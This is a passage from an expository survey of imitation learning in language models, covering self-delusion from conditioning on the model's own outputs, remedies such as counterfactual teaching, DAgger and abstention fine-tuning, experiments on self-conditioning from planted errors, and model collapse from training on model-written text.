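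Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that uses a live expert who can see the hidden information. Each training game runs as follows:

1. The developer draws a value of the hidden information θ and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model gives a probability to each action the expert might take, then samples its own action from these probabilities.
3. The expert looks at the same history and reveals what it would have done. The model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that action.
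4. The developer discards the expert's action and adds the model's action to the history.
5. The environment responds to the model's action. The model has predicted this response too, and its loss is the ordinary log-loss on what happened. The next round starts from step 2.

Step 3 is called counterfactual teaching because the expert's action never takes place. Step 5 is factual teaching. The model is penalized only for giving the expert's action a low probability, not for the action it took itself.

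This trains the intervening update because the model chooses its actions without seeing θ, so they carry no information about it. Among training games with the same visible history, the mix of values of θ therefore depends only on how common each value was initially and how well it explains the observations. That mix is P(θ | do(a), o). The model minimizes log-loss by matching the frequencies of the expert's answers across this mix, so it learns the right probabilities without anyone writing down the formula.

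In the five-armed bandit, some games begin with a failed pull of arm 3. If the expert made that pull, arm 3 is the best arm in 33% of these games, and the expert pulls it again in 27%. If the model made the pull, arm 3 is the best arm in only 8%, and an expert taking over would choose it in 14%. A model trained on stored records learns to pull arm 3 again 27% of the time, rather than the 14% it would learn from counterfactual teaching.

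The procedure resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert corrects a learner's errors as the learner acts. It differs in that even a learner that already predicts the expert perfectly, and so would gain little from DAgger, still needs the expert's answers. On a helpline, an adviser with the caller's file open would have to follow the model's conversations and, at every turn, write down the reply they would have given. This takes far more of an expert's time than saving transcripts.

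In language, the same word is different evidence depending on who wrote it, so a model's self-delusion will continue if it does not distinguish its own words from the user's. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word and its intervened version as two different symbols. This raises the number of possible histories for three binary symbols from eight to 64.

### Why the method fails on stored records

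Suppose a developer tries counterfactual teaching on a record in which the expert opened box 1 and found the prize. The loss on the expert's choice is easy to compute, but if the model samples box 2, the record does not show what was in it. The developer could switch to a record in which the expert opened box 2, but in that game the prize was in box 2. A model trained on records spliced together like this would learn that whichever box it picks contains the prize, which is the original delusion.

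Adding more records only creates more chances to make the same mistake. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from stored records an open problem and argued that any solution would need assumptions about the hidden information.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) solves a special case. The method assumes that the hidden information stays the same throughout each record, and that every combination of situation and action recurs endlessly within it. The model can then count, separately for each record, how often each outcome followed each action and how often the expert took that action. When the model acts, it compares the results of its actions with the outcome counts in each record, gives more weight to the records that fit, and imitates the experts in those. It never uses its own choices as evidence of which records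 fit. The paper proves that with infinitely many endless records, this gives exactly the intervening policy.

The bandit meets these conditions because the expert pulls each wrong arm 10% of the time, so a long enough record shows how often each of the five arms pays out. The box game fails them because its expert never opens the wrong box. An expert who sometimes errs is therefore easier to learn from here than one who is always right. Conversations are also far from meeting the conditions, since a helpline transcript would have to show the adviser giving every possible reply many times with the same file open.

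*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also uses stored records alone, but removes a different error. In its example, airline staff set ticket prices using knowledge of seasons and events that the records omit. The prices also depend on fluctuating operating costs, which the staff do not know when they set their margins. The method assumes that this second influence is noise added to the expert's action, and that it fades within a known number of steps. Older history is then independent of the current noise, so the method uses it to separate the expert's intentions from the noise. In a simulation of ticket pricing, the method came closest to the expert, while ordinary imitation did little better than random pricing.

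However, the method aims at the expert's average action given the whole history, including past actions. It therefore conditions on those actions as evidence of what the expert knew, which is correct when the expert chose them but wrong when the model did. The theorem reflects this in its bound on the imitator's shortfall, which over T steps is at most proportional to T²(ε + δ), where ε is the error left after training and δ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge the history fails to reveal. Better training reduces ε but not δ. Shao and colleagues also point out that recovering the expert's policy from such records is generally impossible without further assumptions, so the problem remains open in its general form.

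### Letting the model explore

Since real records rarely meet the conditions of their theorem, Vuorio and colleagues built a practical method that also lets the model act in the environment. The model explores while a second network learns to infer θ from the results. Because the exploring model cannot see θ, the network does not learn to treat the model's actions as evidence about θ. The developer then uses this network to estimate θ in each of the expert's records, and trains the model to imitate the expert given the estimate. The method requires an environment that returns real outcomes, but it doesn't require a reward signal or questions to the expert.

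In the bandit, with 100 rounds per game, the method came close to the ideal intervening policy. Ordinary imitation came just as close to the conditioning policy and did much worse than the expert. Vuorio and colleagues also tried three simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander where only the expert knew whether the controls had been swapped. Their method matched training with a live expert in two tasks and came close in the third. The method relies on the hidden information staying fixed for the whole interaction. That would not be true for a car that drives from a dry road onto an icy one.

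### Retraining on the model's own runs

A simpler approach is to let the model act on its mistaken predictions, record what happens, and train it on the records. If a model plays the box game 1,000 times, it will find about 500 frogs, and a model retrained on these games will assign a probability of about 1/2 to a prize. Douglas and colleagues prove that this removes the delusion in general. The hidden information has to be drawn afresh for each run, independently of what the model does, and the record has to include the outcome, but nobody has to reveal the hidden information.

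Their padlock experiment tested this. After training on the experts' games, the model played its own games, flipping one switch per turn, and the researchers relabelled a game as a failure if the model had not found the code. They compared the retrained model with one trained only on random play.

| Training | Delusion measure | Padlocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert records | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Expert records, then the model's own runs | 0.18 | 17.1% |
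| Random play only | not measured | 0.05% |

The delusion fell by a factor of nearly eight, but the model opened hardly any more padlocks. This is expected, because retraining taught the model that its guesses were guesses but did not reveal the five switch positions that changed at random. Those five switches have 32 possible settings, and a player who flips each switch at most once tries at most six settings, so the chance of success is at most 6/32, or 19%.

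The failure labels are a truth signal because they came from checking each attempt against the padlock's real code. Without them, retraining would only have reinforced the model's guesses. A padlock always shows whether an attempt was right, but most conversations don't. In the example where the model guesses that Maxwell wrote a research paper, someone would have to look up the author and add the answer to the record.

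Retraining can also fix the predictor-policy incoherence in the card game, where a model asked to win usually starts with a heart. The developer asks the model to win, keeps only the games it wins, retrains it on them, and repeats. After the first round, the model always follows a diamond with two more diamonds, so a diamond start now wins every time and a heart start wins half the time. Each later round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, which go from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on an optimal policy if the original model gives every action a nonzero probability. They also retrained a tic-tac-toe model on its own games, and in two rounds its average score when moving first against a random opponent rose from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win. But keeping only won games is an implicit reward signal, so this is no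 longer pure imitation.

### When a long interaction makes up for missing information

A model that updates correctly still starts out knowing less than the expert. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) analyses when it can catch up. In the paper's setting, a hidden context, such as which arm is best, stays fixed throughout an episode, and the learner can use the entire history so far. The paper compares off-policy learners, which train only on the expert's histories, with on-policy learners, which train on their own. An on-policy learner needs either a live expert or an environment where it can practise until its behaviour resembles the expert's.

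An on-policy learner can match the expert if the history eventually reveals enough of the context to act on and the learner can recover from early mistakes with a limited loss of reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in a long enough episode, the learner's average shortfall per step is then at most εH, where ε is the learner's long-run error in imitating the expert, measured on the learner's own histories, and H is the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. If ε falls to zero, the shortfall disappears. For off-policy learners, the bound adds up every error since the start of the episode. In some problems the shortfall is that large, so a learner whose error falls to zero on the expert's histories can still do badly for ever when it acts on its own.

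Both kinds of learner played the five-armed bandit for 2,000 rounds, in settings that varied in how often the expert erred and how informative the payouts were. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the payouts carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings and failed completely in others, with a sharp boundary between the two. Where it failed, it kept repeating its first choice and was right 20% of the time, no better than chance.

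A short calculation shows why the boundary is sharp. Suppose the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time, as before. The best arm pays out with probability p and the others with probability 1 − p. A conditioning model has become nearly certain that arm 3 is best, although arm 1 is. It therefore pulls arm 3 60% of the time and every other arm 10%. The logarithm of the odds of arm 3 against arm 1 then changes, on average per pull, by

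0.5 ln 6 − 0.7 (2p − 1) ln(p / (1 − p)).

The first term comes from the model's own choices, which it counts as the expert's, and the second comes from the payouts.

| Best arm pays | Other arms pay | Push from own choices | Correction from payouts | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0.90 | 0.38 | +0.51 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 1.23 | −0.33 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 1.86 | −0.96 |

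If the net change is positive, the false belief tends to grow and the model can stay on arm 3 forever; otherwise, if it is negative, the model eventually escapes. The sign changes at p ≈ 0.86, so a small difference in payout rates decides whether the model recovers. An intervening model has only the correction term, so it recovers at any payout rate except 50%.

Swamy and colleagues found that giving a model the last five steps lowered the performance of ordinary imitation in two simulated running tasks, even though the history contains clues about the context. The history also contains the model's own actions, which it misinterprets and then repeats. Developers of self-driving cars had already noticed models repeating their last steering or braking action in this way. The on-policy learner with a live expert showed no such sharp decline.

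Practising without an expert is harder than the theory suggests. One such method, generative adversarial imitation learning, learns a score that separates the model's behaviour from the expert's and trains the model to score well. On Vuorio and colleagues' three control tasks, it beat ordinary imitation on the lunar lander but did worse on the other two.

A helpline could easily violate both of Swamy and colleagues' conditions. The relevant fact in the file may never come up during the call, and a caller who has acted on bad advice may be unable to undo what they did. Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee only covers the average over a long episode, so it doesn't help someone who asks one question and leaves.

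### Asking the demonstrator when unsure

Counterfactual teaching needs the expert at every step of training. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that learns while in use and asks for help less and less often. It starts with a list of possible demonstrator policies and a weight for each. At every step, it takes the policies with the most weight and finds the lowest probability that any of them gives to each action. It takes each action with that probability and, with the remaining probability, hands the decision to the demonstrator.

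For example, suppose two policies are still plausible. One gives actions X and Z probabilities of 50% each, and the other gives them 30% and 70%. The imitator takes X with probability 30% and Z with probability 50%, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 20% of the time. Only the demonstrator's actions change the weights, so the imitator never treats its own actions as evidence of how the demonstrator behaves.

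Let w be the initial weight of the demonstrator's true policy, |A| the number of possible actions, and α a cut-off that determines how many policies the imitator considers. A smaller α makes it more cautious. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy remains under consideration for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

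S = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The imitator may ask infinitely often, but the probability of asking must fall towards zero because the sum is finite. Unlike most earlier theory, the result does not assume the environment restarts after each attempt, so it covers situations where a mistake cannot be undone.

Another theorem concerns events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout, such as a disaster that a careful person would almost never cause. The less likely the event under the demonstrator, the lower the bound on its probability under the imitator, provided that the true policy stays under consideration. The theorem shows that the risk vanishes in the limit, but for realistic numbers the bound is too weak to certify any practical system. The proof gives a bound below 1 for an event within t steps only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less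 than exp(−(t²S)^(1/3)). With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.1 and ten steps, this threshold is about 1 in 10^99.

The algorithm did much better in a small simulation than the theorems guarantee. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurant features for three clients who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million possible policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the demonstrator an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

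The theory assumes that the demonstrator's policy is on the imitator's list of candidates and depends only on the history they share. A demonstrator who looks at a private file violates the second assumption. In the box game, an imitator that watches the expert for long enough learns that the expert opens each box half the time. All the plausible policies then agree, so the imitator stops asking, picks a box at random, and finds a frog in half its games, although the expert never finds one. It asks only when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do, so being unsure where the frog is doesn't make it ask.

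### Rewriting the demonstrations to fit what the model knows

To stop a model from guessing, a developer can change the demonstrations to show what an honest speaker with the model's knowledge would say, including "I don't know". This remedy follows directly from Schulman's argument about fine-tuning. The other repairs correct only what the model infers from a guess.

Before fine-tuning, the developer asks the model each question several times and compares its answers with the correct one. If the model is right often enough, the developer keeps the recorded answer, and otherwise replaces it with an admission of ignorance. The fine-tuning is still ordinary imitation with log-loss.

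This also makes conditioning less harmful. Suppose a model knows the author of 40% of the papers people ask about, and has ten equally likely candidates for each of the rest. If it always names someone, it is right 46% of the time (40% from knowledge and 6% from lucky guesses), but after conditioning on its own answer it may assign 95% probability to the author it named. If it names an author only when it knows one, a name in its earlier answer is good evidence, because the model's statements now depend on the facts in much the same way as a knowledgeable demonstrator's did.

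This method gets its truth signal from a set of correct answers. The records can supply these if every recorded answer is true, but if they contain popular errors, a model that has learned the same errors will seem to know the answers. Lucky guesses can also pass for knowledge. If a question counts as known when at least eight of ten sampled answers are right, a model guessing among ten authors will almost never pass, but one that guesses independently each time at a yes-or-no question will pass 5.5% of the time. If the model instead repeats the same guess in every sample, it will pass on about half of yes-or-no questions, however many samples are taken.

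Becker and colleagues' tests on biographies suggest that abstention learned this way carries over to new questions, but that the model also leaves out some true claims. The developer therefore has to decide how much useful information to give up for fewer errors. The test of what the model knows can also go out of date, because the model may forget facts during fine-tuning, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

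In the rewritten helpline transcripts, the model should usually ask for missing information rather than say "I don't know", since the caller can often supply it. This requires someone to go through the old calls with the files open and mark which advice depended on something the caller had not said.

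## When the model's own mistakes are in the conversation

A model that has learned to admit ignorance will still sometimes say something false. The false statement stays in the history the model uses to predict what comes next, and it can cause further errors in three ways. It can lead to a situation the demonstrator never faced, so the records contain no example to imitate. It can suggest that the speaker is unreliable, and a good predictor will then imitate an unreliable speaker. Or the model can take the statement as true, which is called self-delusion. These mechanisms are easy to confuse because each makes further errors more likely, but they have different remedies.

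### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

A car that imitates an expert driver may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The expert never drove there, so the records don't show how to steer back, and the next error becomes more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound on this compounding error. Let ε be the share of steps at which the model disagrees with the expert, in situations from the expert's records. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the model's total penalty over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound contains T² because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can make every later step go wrong.

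For example, suppose a model keeps a yes-or-no record in which each entry depends on the previous one, and it slips in 1% of steps. If someone always supplied the correct previous entry, it would make one mistake in 100 entries. When it builds on its own entries, a slip makes every later entry wrong until another slip cancels it. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for such cases gives the expected number of wrong entries as

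T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε),

which is about 29 for 100 entries.

Their remedy, DAgger, first trains a policy on the expert's records. It then runs the policy, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the data, and trains again. After enough rounds, the extra loss is at most about uTε, where ε is now measured on the learner's own runs and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra loss then grows only in proportion to T, provided mistakes are easy to undo.

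Many researchers took the T² bound to mean that imitation from stored records must deteriorate over long histories. Foster and colleagues showed that imitation with log-loss can avoid this. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the learner's shortfall in total reward is at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, and n is the number of recorded histories. With 1,000 policies, 10,000 histories and 99% confidence, this is about 1% of R, whether a history has ten steps or ten thousand.

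The proof is based on the first disagreement between learner and demonstrator. Until then, both have taken the same actions and reached the same situations. The chance that they ever disagree during a run is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so stored records are enough to control it. The loss from a disagreement is at most R, however early it happens.

The result holds only if the demonstrator's policy is among those the learner considers and what happens next depends only on things the learner can see, which excludes the box game. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, so that |Π| does not grow with the length of the history. If every step adds its own reward, R and the shortfall grow, but only in proportion to the length. Demonstrators who vary their actions at random, as writers do, are harder to imitate. The shortfall then shrinks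 only in proportion to 1/√n, and if every step adds its own reward, the number of histories needed can grow with the square of their length.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when no available policy matches the demonstrator, for instance because the model is too small. If the best available model has a squared distance of ε² from the demonstrator, measured between distributions over whole texts, log-loss may select a model whose squared distance is about H times as large, where H is the number of word-pieces in the text. The paper proves that no training objective that adds up separate penalties for each step can avoid a factor of this order in general. A different estimator can keep the factor constant, but it is computationally impractical. Compounding error is therefore a risk for imitators,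 but it comes from the model's limitations, so a more capable model should suffer less from it.

### Inferring an unreliable speaker

A perfect predictor has no such limitations, but its own mistakes still make further mistakes more likely. In the two-speaker example, where careful speakers are right 95% of the time and careless ones 40%, the model's first statement is true 67.5% of the time. Its second is true 78.7% of the time if the first was true, and 44.2% of the time if the first was false.

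The average does not change, because

0.675 × 0.787 + 0.325 × 0.442 = 0.675.

The model's average accuracy stays at 67.5% at every later step, because a perfect imitator that samples from its predictions produces each possible history as often as it occurs in the records, where 67.5% of statements at each position are true. But the runs increasingly differ from one another. After ten statements, 46% of runs contain at most one falsehood, and the model's next statement in these is true about 95% of the time. Another 47% contain at least four falsehoods, and the next statement in these is true about 40% of the time. Someone who saw only a bad run might think the model was getting worse, but runs in which it seems to improve are about as common.

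A decline in accuracy averaged over many runs therefore needs another explanation. One possibility is that the model isn't sampling from its probabilities. Suppose each question has one true and one false answer, and the model always gives the more probable one. It starts with a true answer and never errs on its own, but a single planted falsehood lowers the probability of the true answer to 44%, and the model then answers every later question falsely. Planting errors can also lower the average without contradicting the calculation, because the experimenter has chosen the bad runs.

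Real models are also imperfect predictors. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether models' average predictions stay constant as they generate more data, using data such as coin tosses, whose order does not matter. Suppose an exact Bayesian predictor sees 50 tosses and then generates many more itself. Its probability of heads after generating them must equal, on average, its probability before, which statisticians call the martingale property. When models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 tosses, the models drifted more often. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and coin tosses are very different from factual claims, but the test shows that average predictions can drift even without new information.

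A model's accuracy can decline steadily over a conversation if it makes mistakes through lack of skill and then infers from them that the speaker is careless. Suppose it garbles one in ten of the true statements it would otherwise have made. Its average accuracy is then 60.8% on the first statement, 58.7% on the second and 56.9% on the third. Without the inference about the speaker, it would stay at 60.8%.

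### Doubting the speaker or believing the statement

A false statement can change what the model infers about the speaker or about the world, depending on what the model already knows. In the example of the research paper with ten equally likely authors, suppose that both kinds of speaker, when wrong, are equally likely to give any of the wrong names. The model names Maxwell, who is not the author.

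If the model has no information about who wrote the paper, conditioning on its own answer raises the probability it assigns to Maxwell being the author from 10% to 67.5%, which is self-delusion. The probability it assigns to the speaker being careful stays at 50%, because careful and careless speakers would each name Maxwell 10% of the time. If the model correctly rules out Maxwell, the probability of Maxwell stays at zero, but the probability that the speaker is careful falls from 50% to 7.7%, so the model also makes more false statements about rivers and vaccines.

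| | Compounding error | Inference about the speaker | Self-delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later answers at risk | Those in situations unlike the records | Those on any subject | Those that depend on the false statement |
| Effect of knowing that the statement is false | Little | Makes the problem worse | Prevents the problem |
| Effect of supplying the correct fact | Helps if it leads back to familiar situations | Does not restore trust in the speaker | Removes the false belief |
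| Effect of a better predictor | Reduces the problem | Can make the problem worse | None, unless it knows more facts |

### Planting errors in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies how models' own errors affect them in a task that needs no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs.

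Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. It fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

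Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell consistently as the share of errors in the history rose. This effect, called self-conditioning, grew stronger with model size within the range of sizes tested.

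Inference about the speaker fits this result better than self-delusion or compounding error. Self-delusion about the total does not explain it, because Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. A model that believed a wrong total and added the next number properly would be marked correct. Compounding error remains possible, since a long list of wrong sums is an unusual text, but it should have affected larger models less. Inference about the speaker could affect them more, because a better predictor should be better at recognising a history written by someone who adds badly. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar, that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors. They did not run the more direct test of whether bad sums also lead to wrong answers on other subjects.

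Some obvious remedies worked poorly. Asking Gemma3 models to check their previous total at each turn helped at first, but the checks soon filled the context and accuracy collapsed. Writing out the reasoning before each answer did not remove the effect either. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only for tasks in which the latest total contains everything the model needs.

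Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three more realistic tests of agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions). They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures on the three tests resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, because repeating an earlier mistake can have several causes.

### When the model takes an error as fact

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), a follow-up with a different task, found errors that look more like self-delusion. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, add two numbers, copy a code and report any code it had seen before. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either of two computers. Serval then raised one count in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs,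 the model continued from the wrong number and still had not corrected it 16 to 20 steps later.

When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count, with a median delay of one step. Self-delusion predicts this, since the correct fact removes the false belief. However, the model may just have been adding one to the last number it saw, which is roughly what the task required.

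In another experiment, irrelevant text before each message made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. When an exact reminder accompanied the text every time, the count never went wrong. Serval also tried giving a single reminder just after the first error, which was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that went wrong in that version, five never recovered, and only four returned to the correct count and kept it to the end. The model's wrong numbers were still in the history, and the model often followed them instead of the correction.

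Serval's results also suggest that earlier errors don't cause every late one. In histories without any mistake so far, he found three errors in recognising repeated codes in 2,682 steps before step 200, and five in 385 steps after it. The numbers are small, but a second computer gave a similar result. Later in a run the model has more codes to remember and has to recall some from further back, so it can get worse without having made a mistake.

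Agents that change files or databases allow a sharper comparison, because an experimenter can change the record of an action without changing its effects. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used tasks such as filling in a weekly plan. They froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, then asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to continue from there. They measured the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries that the model got right.

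In one version, they left the mistake in the record and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value. This raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length. In another version, they rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, although the plan still contained the wrong one. This lowered the share to 44%, from 50% with the original record. If the main problem were inference about the speaker, removing a mistake from the record should have raised the share. It apparently fell because the models took the rewritten record as evidence that the entry needed no more work. The comparison is imperfect because the note came from a user, while the rewritten entry looked like the agent's own action.

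A second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues tested the same records with a database change present and with it missing. When the change was present, a message confirming that it had succeeded raised the rate of completed tasks to 49%, from 38% with a message reporting failure. When the change was missing, the same confirmation lowered the rate from 45% to 28%. Trusting such a record is usually sensible, but it does harm when the record doesn't match the actual state of the database. Such mismatches also arise without an experimenter creating them. In the original runs of the planning task, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and 393 of these contained a wrong value that the agent had received confirmation of setting.

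*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in longer tasks. For example, an agent that leaves out a filter early in a data analysis may treat the resulting table as correct in every later step, so the final report can be consistent but wrong.

### Why thinking models do better

Sinha and colleagues got a different result in the running-total task with thinking models, which write out long reasoning before each answer. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed stable at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

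These models' immunity to self-conditioning does not show that imitation can overcome it, because their training included reward. A model rewarded for right answers gets no reward for following errors with more errors, and the reward is also a truth signal. Sinha and colleagues offer reward training as one explanation of the immunity.

Their other explanation, which doesn't involve reward, is that thinking models handle each turn almost independently of earlier ones. The system deletes their earlier reasoning from the history, and their new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. An ordinary Gemma3 model improved when it saw only its most recent turns, which supports this explanation. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks an ordinary model to reason step by step, did not eliminate self-conditioning. But the models in that experiment stopped reasoning unless the history included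 their earlier reasoning, so they differed from the thinking models in both training and history, and the result can't show which difference mattered. A better test would delete the earlier reasoning of a model that had learned to reason only by imitation.

The immunity also does not cover every task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two incorrect solutions written by a model. They told the models to check these solutions before answering. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. Stronger models lost less. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on the 2025 competition, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.75% on the 2024 problems.

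Even when the models were told that the solution was wrong, their scores still fell sharply on most tests. Cheng and colleagues studied the new errors in a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. The models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written without it. Neither inference about the speaker nor self-delusion explains this similarity well. Imitating a careless speaker would produce more errors, but not especially similar ones, and self-delusion would require a model to treat a solution as correct after being told it was wrong. The likelier cause is a more basic tendency to continue patterns in the text, which prediction training encourages whether or not the patterns lead to true answers.

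The two tasks differ in how much the model has to engage with the error. In the running-total task, the history contained only totals, and a thinking model could work without most of them. Cheng and colleagues gave their models a complete line of reasoning and asked them to examine it.

Cheng and colleagues also showed that imitation can teach a model to recover from wrong drafts to some extent. They built 80,000 training examples, half with a correct draft solution and half with an incorrect one. Each demonstration for an incorrect draft contained a judgment that the draft was wrong, followed by a new solution that did not refer to it. After ordinary fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 18% to 41% on the 2024 competition, but only from 19% to 21% on the 2025 one. The model also became worse at using correct drafts. The method needed no reward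 for the model's answers, but it needed a truth signal, because they used verified answers to sort the drafts into correct and incorrect.

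## Training on records that contain the model's own mistakes

Developers train later models on saved transcripts of conversations with earlier ones. People also publish text that models wrote, and it ends up among the web pages collected for training. Either way, a later model learns to predict records that contain an earlier model's mistakes. Some of these records show that a statement was wrong, because a user objected or a program crashed, but others have nothing that marks the mistake.

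### Relearning from one's own text

Ortega and colleagues remark that if a model's own text makes up much of its new training data, relearning from that data will only confirm the model's delusions. Suppose the model writes accounts of 1,000 rounds of the box game, including what was in the box each time. It picks a box at random, but writes that the prize was inside because the expert it learned from never found a frog. A model retrained on these accounts again predicts a prize with certainty, since all 1,000 include one. Retraining on real outcomes reduced the delusion in the padlock experiment, but text that the model wrote alone contains no real outcomes.

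The same is true of ordinary errors. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give a short proof. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to a text y. Training on y moves the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log p(y), which makes y more probable. If the texts are samples from the model itself, the average direction is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

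because the probabilities always sum to 1. On average, then, the model stays where it was. The earlier result that log-loss favours matching the recorded frequencies implies this too, since here those frequencies are the model's own.

### The error floor

Suppose that 10% of the statements people write are false, and that an existing model, trained on worse sources, makes false statements 30% of the time. An exact learner reproduces the error rate of whatever it reads. In each round, the developer assembles a new corpus, of which the current model writes a share s and people write the rest. If the current model's error rate is e, the next model's is

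s × e + (1 − s) × 10%.

| Share written by the model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 30% | 28% | 26.2% | 24.6% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When people write half of each corpus, the gap between the model's error rate and theirs halves every round. The model's error rate approaches their 10% but never falls below it, because no part of any corpus has a lower error rate.

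The table assumes that each corpus replaces the last, but web archives keep old text. Suppose instead that the collection starts with one batch of the text that is 30% false, and every round adds another batch, half written by people and half by the latest model. The error rate then falls from 30% to 25%, 22.5% and 20.9% over the first three rounds, and is still 12.2% after 100 rounds.

In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) prove a general bound for collections that grow in this way. Suppose a fraction α of each addition is real data, and a learner given n clean examples gets within a distance of order n^(−p) of the true distribution, where a larger p means faster learning. After t rounds on the mixed data, the distance is at most of order t^(−min(p, α)), with an extra logarithmic factor when p = α. In the example, α is 1/2 and learning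 is exact, so the distance shrinks like 1/√t.

The "true distribution" here is only the one that the real data come from. Wang and colleagues add that if those data have a fixed bias, the model converges to the bias at the same rate. People's false statements, which make up 10% of what they say, are a bias of this kind. For the model to converge on the truth, the bias has to fade over the rounds, so someone has to keep improving the human data.

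Assuming that the model learns its training data exactly is also optimistic. Suppose it gets wrong one in ten of the statements it would otherwise have made correctly. Trained only on human text, a tenth of which is false, it errs 19% of the time. If it then writes half of each new corpus and humans write the rest, its error rate rises to 23.1%, then 24.9%, and settles at 26.4%. If it writes the whole corpus, errors accumulate and the rate climbs towards 100%.

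### What finite samples add

Real training also uses a limited number of samples. If an answer has a probability of 1% and the model writes 100 answers, there is a 37% chance that this one is not among them. A learner that matches frequencies then gives it a probability of zero, and training on the model's own text can never restore it. "Model collapse" is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when models train repeatedly on text that models wrote. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simplified statistical model of language that collapse is unavoidable if training uses only such text, and estimates how much of it the training data can contain before collapse occurs.

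A model trained on limited samples of its own answers can stay equally accurate on average. Suppose a model answers each of many yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and each round of training uses ten of its own answers to each question. Average accuracy stays at 70%, but the proportion of correct answers to any single question changes at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, and stays there. The chance that two answers to the same question disagree starts at 42% and falls by a tenth of its current value each round. Eventually the model is always right on about 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so repeated sampling can no longer be used to identify which answers were guesses.

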